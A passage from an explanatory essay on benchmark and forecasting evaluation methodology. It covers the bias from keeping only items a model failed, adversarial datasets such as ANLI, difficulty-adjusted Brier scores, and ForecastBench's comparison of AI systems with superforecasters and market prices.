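| at least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the average rainfall it would expect if at least 20 mm fell |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B forecasts 20 mm whenever it expects that number to beat A's forecast, so that the hour counts |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm, or at least 20 mm fell | B does the same, and otherwise raises low forecasts to 19.9 mm in case it pours |
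| A forecast at least 20 mm | B can do nothing, but A can avoid the whole comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm |

Keeping questions on which a crowd is unsure resembles the last of these, with the crowd as System A. The challenger can't affect the selection, so honest forecasts are still its best strategy. But that doesn't make the comparison fair, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. A crowd also has little reason to avoid a comparison, but an AI company might have one if its own model provided the reference forecast.

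### Keeping the items that a model failed

An exam question has a fixed correct answer, but a model's response to it can vary from one run to the next. Suppose models A and B each have an 80% chance of passing each item in a 1,000-item test. A designer runs A once and keeps only the roughly 200 items it failed.

On the recorded run, A scores 0% on those items. On a new run, it should score about 80% on them, and so should B. A missed the items by chance, not because they are unusually hard, and that chance doesn't carry over to a new run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

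Models also fail items for reasons other than luck. Some items are hard for every model, and some expose a weakness that only one model has. In each row below, A and B both pass 80% of the full test, and the designer keeps the 200 items that A failed.

| Why A failed the 200 items | A's recorded run | A's fresh run | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck on that run | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| The items are too hard for both models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
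| Stable weaknesses that B doesn't share | 0% | 0% | 80% |

(In the last row, B has its own weaknesses, which are unrelated to A's, so it fails a fifth of these items as it does everywhere else.)

The recorded score is 0% in every case, so it contains no information about A. A fresh run removes the effect of luck, but A still looks far worse than B in the last row, although the two are equally good. On the 200 items that B failed, B would look far worse than A.

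Most tests have a mixture of items. If p is A's chance of passing an item, and the designer keeps only items that A failed k times in a row, then A's expected score on a fresh run is

average of p(1 − p)ᵏ / average of (1 − p)ᵏ

where both averages are over all the original items. Suppose A always passes 700 of the 1,000 items, always fails 100 and passes the other 200 half the time. After one recorded failure, 200 items remain and the fresh score is 25%. After four, about 112 remain and the fresh score is 5.6%. Repeated attempts therefore help to find items that A really can't do, if there are any. If A has an 80% chance on every item, requiring four failures leaves one or two items out of 1,000, and A still has an 80% chance of passing each.

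### Making the selection fairer

The simplest safeguard is to leave the answers used to select questions out of the reported results. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the models they used for screening score low but above zero when they retry the accepted questions, because their answers vary between runs. A rise from 0% to a few percent on such a test may reflect only this variation.

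A separate selection sample works well if the designer selects whole topics instead of single items. Suppose a test has 20 topics with 50 items each, and a model has an 80% chance of passing every item. Its lowest topic score will be about 69% by luck alone. If the designer writes new items for that topic, the model's score should return to about 80%. If the topic is difficult for the model, the score will stay low. Halawi and colleagues' second set of questions served the same purpose for their 30–70% band.

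Using several adversary models reduces the effect of any one model's particular weaknesses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are too hard for all current models, and each model also fails 150 of the other 950, independently of which ones other models fail. Every model then scores 80% on the full test. If the designer keeps only the 200 items that one adversary fails, a new model of equal skill scores about 63% on them. If the designer keeps only the items that three adversaries all fail, about 54 remain, including the 50 hard ones, and the new model scores about 6%.

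That is much fairer, but the adversaries still score 0% and the newcomer doesn't. Real models also share more weaknesses than this example assumes, especially if they are related, which is why Phang and colleagues' tests penalised the adversary's relatives. So a ranking should leave out the adversaries, or at least mark them clearly. The designer can still compare the three adversaries with each other on fresh runs, since the filter treated them alike. This stricter rule also leaves a much smaller test and, for the reasons in the previous section, a larger share of wrong answer keys.

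### Writing new items against each new model

Dynamic benchmarks add or replace items over time, often in response to what current models can do, so they can repeat this kind of selection for every generation of models.

ANLI, the language inference dataset from an earlier section, was an early example. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and asked them for a statement that fit the label but that a model would mislabel. Writers saw the model's answer after each try and had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. At least two other people checked each statement the model mislabeled. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and used it as the next target.

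The test sets, A1, A2 and A3, contain only statements that the model misclassified. The table compares the three targets on these sets and on MNLI, an ordinary language inference test. Random guessing is right about 33% of the time.

| Model | A1 | A2 | A3 | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, target in round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, target in round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
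| RoBERTa, target in round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |

Each model has the lowest score in the table on the test set it helped create. On A2, the round 2 target does worse than the older BERT, although it is clearly better than BERT on MNLI.

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) points out that BERT scores zero on A1 by construction. In the later rounds, the writers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random training seed, and each attempt went to one of them at random. A statement that fooled one model might not fool another, so the scores could rise above zero. They were still well below chance, which suggests that the writers had mostly found weaknesses that all the models shared. BERT also missed the A1 items by a wide margin, giving the correct label an average probability of only about 10% to 13%, depending on the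 type of item.

The first gains on such a test can be large without much improvement elsewhere. When Nie and colleagues added the training data from the first round, BERT's score on A1 rose from 0% to 44.2%, though random guessing would have raised it to 33%. BERT's score on MNLI fell from 86.7% to 86.3%, and its score on A3 rose by only half a point.

ANLI also produced a measure without this problem, the share of all writers' statements that fooled the model and passed the human check. It fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third, when Nie and colleagues added new kinds of text, it rose slightly to 8.6%, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. This rate counts the model's successes as well as its failures, so it is a better sign of progress than the scores on A1 to A3, provided the writers were equally good in each round.

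*Dynabench* (2021) turned the method into a public platform for several language tasks. In each round, people look for examples that fool the best current model. Developers can then use these examples to test models and train better ones, which was meant to create a "virtuous cycle". A similar project, Beat the AI, found a warning sign: people also did worse on the items when the writers had faced a stronger model.

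### Why repeated rounds can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether this cycle can keep producing better models. In their basic version, developers train a model on a collection of items, annotators find all its failures, and those failures go into the collection for the next round. At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer.

Suppose each model fails at most a share ε = 1% of the collection it was trained on. The first model fails 1% of all items, and these failures make up half of the second collection. The second model fails at most 1% of that collection, so it fails at most 2% of the first model's failures, or 0.02% of all items. If we add a third model and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three fail together. Counting every pair in the same way shows that this happens on at most 11ε²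 of the items, or 0.11%.

So three rounds can reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε², if the original collection is representative enough. But Shirali and colleagues prove that more rounds may not help, because in the worst case the error stays above ε²/8 however many rounds there are.

But models can forget what they learned in earlier rounds. Each round's failures become a smaller part of the collection as later rounds add more. If the collection has 100 equal parts, a model could fail every item in one part and still have an overall error of only 1%.

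Wrong or arbitrary labels make the problem worse, because no model can learn them. Suppose 4% of yes/no items have random labels. A model fails half of those, or 2% of all items. If it fails 1% of the other items, then about two thirds of the failures that annotators collect have random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that such items can make up a substantial part of the collection for many rounds. Checks like ANLI's are therefore essential, although they can miss a wrong label that people agree on.

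A more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³ after nine rounds. The organisers run three rounds, combine the models, and use the combined model's failures to start another three rounds, then do this once more. Shirali and colleagues think adding further levels may be impractical, and they knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds.

To see whether the worst case is realistic, they simulated the basic version on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. They used only items that one model had classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible. On both datasets, the average error levelled off above zero. Runs that went badly early on tended to stay bad, even with more rounds.

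The theory optimistically assumes that annotators can find every kind of failure, which favors dynamic benchmarks. But AI companies don't build today's models by taking a vote among small classifiers, so the exact powers of ε probably matter little in practice. The theory also concerns whether a benchmark leads to better models, and a benchmark that doesn't can still measure models accurately.

### Harder items or a worse model?

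When a score falls after a benchmark adds harder items, the cause could be the items, the model or both. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two with a formula:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of items at difficulty h) × (accuracy at difficulty h)

Adding hard items changes the share of items at each level of difficulty. If the model hasn't changed, its accuracy at each level should stay the same. You can therefore estimate its score on the original test by weighting its accuracies on the new test by the original shares.

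Suppose last year's model passed 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, so it scored 84% on a test with 80% easy items. This year's model passes 96% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, but scores 73% on a new test with equal numbers of each. It looks worse, but with last year's mix it would score 86.8%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They rated each picture's difficulty by how often a range of other models got it wrong, and made a harder dataset in which half the pictures were ordinary and half were among the most difficult. They trained a convolutional network, which is designed for images, and a simpler neural network on each dataset.

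| Training and test | Convolutional network | Simpler network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained and tested on the original data | 77.11% | 43.24% |
| Trained and tested on the harder data | 69.05% | 26.60% |
| Trained on the harder data, tested on the original | 76.69% | 33.84% |
| Estimate of the row above from the formula | 76.42% | 33.58% |

The estimates are very close. They also show that the two drops in score have different causes. The convolutional network lost about 8 points, nearly all because the items were harder. The simpler network lost 16.6 points, and more than half of that was a real decline, since it also did 9.4 points worse on the original data.

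The method works only if the hard items in the new test are a fair sample of the original items at the same difficulty. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues balanced the classes among the hard items in a set of clothing pictures, the estimate for the simpler network was 78.75% but the true figure was 74.97%. The difficulty ratings also have to come from models built with methods that predate the adversarial rounds, because the benchmark may have influenced later methods.

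Selecting items that one model failed breaks the first condition for that model. In the example with A and B, A's recorded score is 0% at every level of difficulty, so no reweighting can recover its real score of 80%. Tests like ANLI have a different problem. Their statements aren't a sample of any ordinary set of items, because people wrote them to fool a model.

### Benchmarks that start near zero

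Several recent benchmarks accept only items that current models fail. This rule partly explains their low scores at launch, and it also magnifies later gains. Suppose the best model passes 800 of 1,000 candidate problems, and the designer publishes the 200 it fails. The next model passes 100 of those 200 but only 750 of the other 800. The overall score rises from 80% to 85%, while the score on the published benchmark rises from zero to 50%. The published benchmark leaves out the 50 problems that the old model passed and the new one fails.

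The models failed contributors' questions in only about 19% of the logged attempts for Humanity's Last Exam, and the benchmark was drawn from those failures. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), every reported score was still below 30% in September 2025. Gemini 3 Pro later got 40.4% on the text-only questions in Zhai and colleagues' study. A reader who saw only the early scores might think that the models could answer few expert-written questions, when they had answered most of the ones that experts tried on them. Wrong answer keys, such as the ones that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found in physics, lowered the scores further.

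*Humanity's Last Exam* screened its questions against several models, whereas *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) describes a set of original olympiad-style mathematics problems screened against only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The organisers rejected a problem or had it revised if it didn't make these models fail. They then gave five models five independent attempts at each of 607 problems. The results from these new attempts exclude the failures that got a problem accepted, and the repetition shows whether a model fails a problem every time or only sometimes.

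Apex, a set of 12 competition problems from 2025, has a much stricter rule. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that four models (Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5) each attempted every candidate problem four times, and a problem got in only if all 16 attempts failed. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, a problem would get in less than 3% of the time, so bad luck can explain few of these failures. But flawed problems would get in easily, so the organisers checked the selected ones by hand for errors and ambiguities.

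By May 2026, about nine months after the selection, the best score on Apex was 80%. With only 12 problems, the standard error could be as high as 12 percentage points, but the rise from zero is far too large to be noise. The selection guaranteed the initial zero, but it doesn't explain the later ability to solve most of these problems, since the older models had failed each one 16 times.

Most of the rise on Apex is probably real, because scores also rose on a test that nobody filtered in this way. The organizers of the USA Mathematical Olympiad choose its problems for high-school students, without regard to what AI models can do. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. Each olympiad has only six problems, and they differ from year to year, but models clearly improved a great deal at this kind of mathematics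 over the same period.

For other benchmarks, designers could measure the built-in part by rerunning the adversaries on the day of release and testing a few comparable models that had no part in the selection. If those models score 15%, a later score of 40% is a gain of 25 points rather than 40.

The Open Problems set in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* doesn't need such a baseline. It contains only research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. As far as Epoch AI knew, no AI system had solved any of them at release either, so people and models both started at zero. A program can check each proposed solution, and every solved problem is a new result in mathematics, whatever the model's overall score.

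## Scoring every item and adjusting for difficulty

A test of near-even items can't show how well a model handles rare events, and most real decisions are about events that are either rare or nearly certain. Banks look for fraud among millions of honest payments, and doctors screen people without symptoms for diseases few of them have. A large part of the skill in such work is using the base rate well.

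Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of frauds (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of honest payments alone (its specificity). In a test on 500 frauds and 500 honest payments, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right.

If 1% of real payments are fraudulent, 10,000 payments will include 100 frauds, and the detector will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 990 of the 9,900 honest payments, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, will be correct.

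The detector is the same in both cases, but anyone who concludes from the balanced test that an alarm means a 90% chance of fraud will make very poor predictions on real payments. The table gives expected Brier scores, with the base rate as the reference.

| Payments | Forecast after an alarm / no alarm | Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced test | 90% / 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
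| Real payments | 90% / 10% | 0.09 | 0.0099 | −8.1 |
| Real payments | 8.3% / 0.1% | 0.0092 | 0.0099 | 0.07 |

Even the last skill score makes the detector look less useful than it is. If investigating a payment costs $10 and missing a fraud costs $1,000, investigating all 10,000 payments costs $100,000, and so does investigating none. Investigating only the alarms costs $10,800, plus $10,000 for the ten missed frauds. The detector therefore saves almost 80%, even though its correct probabilities never come near 50%.

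### Reweighting to the real mix

If the tester drew the frauds and the honest payments at random, he can correct the balanced result without collecting more data. He gives each item a weight:

weight = share of its class in real use / share of its class in the test

Each fraud gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each honest payment gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 450 correct alarms then count as 9 and the 50 false alarms as 99, so 9/108, or 8.3%, of alarms are correct. The same method works with any groups, such as the difficulty levels that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used.

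Large weights also magnify noise. Suppose another detector with the same sensitivity raises no false alarms on the 500 honest payments. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, only 60% of its alarms on real payments would be for actual fraud. The tester would need many more honest payments to estimate the rate more precisely, and adding frauds wouldn't help.

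Reweighting also requires the items in each class to resemble the real ones. If the tester chose honest payments that looked suspicious, the measured false-alarm rate would be too high, and reweighting the whole class would not correct it. A filter that keeps only items with a reference forecast near 50% is worse, because it leaves no long shots to reweight.

### Separate scores and differences

The simplest alternative is to keep every item and report a separate score for each base-rate group, as Hamill and Juras suggested for their islands. An overall average can depend heavily on which questions a test includes. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between the seven models accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to measure the share due to models precisely, but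 the paper's advice to report scores by type of question seems sound.

The difficulty groups shouldn't depend on the outcomes, for the reasons in the previous section. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) averages the forecasts of the systems it tests and sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain that average is. *TimeSeek* does much the same with market prices. A group's score is less precise than the overall score, because a fifth of the questions gives a standard error more than twice as large.

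A second method compares the forecaster with a reference on each item:

difference = (forecast − outcome)² − (reference forecast − outcome)²

A negative difference means the forecaster did better. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, uses the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts as the reference. The forecaster can't change the reference's error, so her best strategy is still to forecast honestly.

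Subtracting the reference forecast's error from a forecaster's error also removes much of the luck from her score. Suppose she forecasts 85% and the reference forecast is 80%. Her squared error is 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.70. After subtracting the reference's squared error, her score is −0.0175 if the event happens and 0.0825 if it doesn't, a difference of only 0.10.

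But if every model answers the same items, subtracting the reference can't change the ranking, because it takes the same amount off every model's average. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, demonstrates this on 130 model set-ups from one round of ForecastBench. The market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all of them. Among the set-ups, a version of GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt came first whether or not the price's error was subtracted.

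### Comparing forecasters who answered different items

Differences do affect the ranking when forecasters answer different items. If there is no market price to subtract, a researcher can estimate each item's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it. This estimate is called an item fixed effect, and the model behind it is

score = forecaster's effect + item's effect + noise

In the invented example below, lower scores are better.

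| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | 2026 questions | Raw average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | 0.08 | – | – | 0.08 |
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.15 |
| New model | – | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The new model has the worst raw average, but it beat the old model by 0.03 on the questions they shared. The panel beat the old model by only 0.02. The fixed effects therefore put the new model 0.01 ahead of the panel, although the two have never answered the same question.

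This assumes that the gap between two forecasters is the same on all questions. Suppose the old model's knowledge was out of date by 2025, and this added 0.02 to its score. With fresh knowledge it would have scored 0.18, so the new model is only 0.01 better than the old one was in 2024, and 0.01 behind the panel. The fixed effects gave the wrong order because they attributed the old model's decline to harder questions.

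The Vaticinus preprint shows that subtracting the price's error and then adding item fixed effects gives the same ranking as using fixed effects alone, because each item's effect already includes the price's error.

### Does the forecast add anything to the price?

A regression that finds the best combination of a forecast and the market price can detect whether a forecaster who scores worse than the market still has information that the price doesn't reflect. None of these scores can detect that. Ana and Ben each had such information, although they were equally good overall.

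Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search for news and make separate forecasts, then a supervisor agent looks into their disagreements. A final statistical step moves the forecast away from 50% to correct for hedging. The regression chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gives this mixture the lowest Brier score:

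mixture = w × system's forecast + (1 − w) × market price

One set of questions came from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each at five dates. The other was the market part of an early ForecastBench round. To score the mixture fairly, Alur and colleagues chose the weight for each question without using that question.

| Questions | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Weight on the system (95% interval) | Mixture's Brier score |
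| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,610 from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the first set, the system scored worse than the market, but a mixture of their forecasts scored better than either alone. If the market's forecast is 60% and the system's is 90%, the mixture is about 70%. Checking only whether the system or the market scored better would have missed this improvement, and finding it didn't require discarding any questions.

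The second row looks like the reverse, with the price adding nothing to the system, because the system's forecast there already took the price into account. Its score matches that of a version with the market price in its prompt (0.075), not that of the version without it (0.085).

A positive weight doesn't prove that the system had extra information, either. If prices are too extreme, mixing in any forecast closer to 50% will improve them, as in the earlier example where a hedger beat a miscalibrated market. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

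The Vaticinus preprint first uses the regression to correct the price for miscalibration. It then adds the forecast to the regression and measures how much the fit to the outcomes improves. The improvement is the average increase, in nats, in the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A gain of 0.09 nats is like raising that probability from 70% to about 77%, and a gain of 0.001 nats is like raising it to 70.07%.

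Adding any variable to a regression improves the fit slightly by chance. With N questions, the average improvement is 1/(2N) nats per forecast, which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. After subtracting this chance improvement, the preprint finds an average gain of 0.0012 nats for the models that ForecastBench itself ran from 2024 to 2026, with no improvement over time. For 23 superforecasters in July 2024, the average gain was 0.091 nats.

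The human figure is much less certain than the gap suggests. Each person answered only about 28 market questions, too few to check the result on held-out questions. In the preprint's comparison of people and models on the same 56 questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.004 to 0.177 nats.

The models' tiny gain doesn't contradict Alur's result, because ForecastBench's own runs use simple prompts, while Alur's system does extensive research. Outside systems with research tools gained slightly more in the preprint, 0.004 nats, but most of that came from a single round.

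Regressions like these work better for groups than for ranking individual models. When the preprint split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half by their regression weights, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench combines several of these methods. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it to compare AI systems with each other and with people. It asks only about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). A new round comes out every two weeks, with 500 yes/no questions for the main comparison.

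Half of the questions are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, from templates and public data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month. Dataset questions can have up to eight forecast dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The two halves have equal weight in the overall score.

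FRI began with plain Brier scores, which were fair while everybody answered the same questions. As newer models joined, they faced questions that older models and people had never seen. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the replacement that FRI introduced in October 2025, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), whose forecasting system used the benchmark, gives the formula:

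adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For a dataset question, the difficulty is an item fixed effect. For a market question on the main leaderboard, it is the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.64, and subtracting the difficulty gives -0.17, which means the forecast was 0.17 better than the market's. Adding the average difficulty back only puts the result on the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

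Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a further conversion:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

Without the adjustment, always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but after readers objected they corrected this to say it is not. On a single question, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects an index of 58 if she reports 70%, and an index of 70 if she reports 100%. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

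FRI also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores, 0.81 for scores relative to other people on the same question, and 0.78 for a version of the skill score. Some simulations included questions whose difficulty for the market was a poor guide to their difficulty for the forecasters. These results are good evidence that the adjustment handles different question sets, but a simulation can't show whether real models and markets behave as its designers assumed.

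FRI guards against outdated models by no longer using a model's forecasts to estimate difficulty once more than a year has passed since its training data ended.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. But GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. FRI has a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive prices, but the comparisons with superforecasters below use the main one, which allows prices and any tools.

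By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute considered it likely that several systems had matched superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for a difference in overall accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

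A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. A small or noisy comparison can also produce one, even if the forecasters differ. FRI noted that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

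Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing the latest AI systems with one set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company said that about eight of them answered each question, while a basic job for a client uses at least 16.

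Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but these objections seem right. Adjusting for difficulty can't resolve them because they are about how the human forecasters worked. FRI's data can support a claim about the median of a few busy individuals in 2024, but not about the best a team of superforecasters could do today.

Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that FRI's July post didn't discuss copying. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

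### The copier line

A forecaster who copies an accurate market price gets a good Brier score, so readers need to know what score copying alone would get. Dominus calculated this in August 2026 from 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and called it the "copier line".

ForecastBench uses two prices, and either could serve as the baseline. The prompt shows the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, while the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the due date. On questions with both prices, the later one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843.

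| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did much better when the prompt included the price, but they would have done even better by repeating it. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the score for copying that price.

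Dominus is a pseudonym, so the method needs checking, but its main steps agree with FRI's own documents. Bastani and colleagues also use the market's Brier score as the difficulty and say that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. The published index also matches the figures. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's on the 57 market questions that had resolved, and the average difficulty was 0.0769. Their adjusted score is therefore 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

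Dominus says that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but the test behind that figure compares them with a later price that wasn't in their prompts. An entry could do slightly worse than the later price and still beat the earlier one, and 35 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard have scores between those of the two prices. FRI told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants to the main leaderboard have tools and could look it up.

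No entry beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) both beat the later price. Dominus argues that it is fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That argument is weaker for Cassi than for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation in earlier tournaments, because FRI singled Cassi out for its rank on this same leaderboard, probably based on many of the same forecasts.

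Matching a price doesn't prove copying. A good forecaster may reach the same number independently, and the superforecasters saw the prices as well. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

### Where entries do relatively well

Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Dominus grouped the forecasts by price and found that the average entry did best, relative to the market, where the price was closest to 50%. The gap between the best and worst price groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

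This matches the pattern in *TimeSeek*, and hedging could explain it, since hedging lowers scores much less on questions near 50%. An entry can therefore improve its adjusted score just by answering more near-even questions, even though the adjustment was supposed to keep the choice of questions from affecting the score.

Dominus also reports that when the market's squared error on a question rises by 0.10, the average entry's error rises by only about 0.067. This doesn't establish that entries catch up on harder questions, because a large market error often means only that the outcome was surprising. Suppose the market price is 90% and a hedger forecasts 70%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and if it doesn't, they are 0.81 and 0.49. The market's error is 0.80 higher when the event doesn't happen and the hedger's is only 0.40 higher, although the question is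 the same. Grouping questions by price avoids this problem.

The superforecasters' result holds despite this criticism. Their questions had a different mix of prices from the full set, so Dominus reweighted the questions using the pattern among the 90 entries that weren't significantly worse than the market. The superforecasters' lead over the market rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

The index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different dates. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The average difficulty of the whole set had risen by 37%, and the formula adds that average to everyone's score. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market, which doesn't have this problem.

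FRI planned to ask superforecasters for new forecasts in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November after talking to people at FRI, and still relied on the July post for ForecastBench.

### What adjustment can't fix

New human forecasts on the same questions would remove the need to extrapolate. For now, the market comparison assumes that beating the price by 0.02 was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. It understates the newer systems' skill if traders have become better since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, and overstates it if the newer questions come from less active markets.

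Luck affects scores even when everyone answers the same questions. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N independent questions is at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and a typical difference of ten percentage points, a gap should be more than 0.02 before anyone takes it seriously. Winning margins can be much smaller, as when the paper's author won a tournament by 0.002.

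Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 American elections, assuming that the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. If their forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, two standard deviations of the difference in scores could be as large as 0.05, more than three times the reported gap. About 40% of the superforecasters' lead came from Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. Elections on the same day also aren't independent, because a national swing can affect all of them.

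Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over bots, on questions Metaculus gives to both, fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. It then fell to the 0.26 mentioned earlier. The last change could easily be chance, but the overall drop is large, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of difficulty.

A difficulty adjustment can't correct for wrongly recorded outcomes. Suppose an event happened but the organisers recorded that it didn't. The market probability was 90%, and a better-informed forecaster gave 99%. Against the recorded outcome, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.98, so after subtracting the market's error, she is still penalised 0.17 although her forecast was more accurate.

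Even after adjusting for difficulty, evaluators also have to choose which questions matter. If one model is better on long shots and another is better on near-even questions, their ranking by overall average depends on how many of each the test includes. A bank looking for fraud and a newspaper covering close elections could reasonably choose different models from the same table of results.
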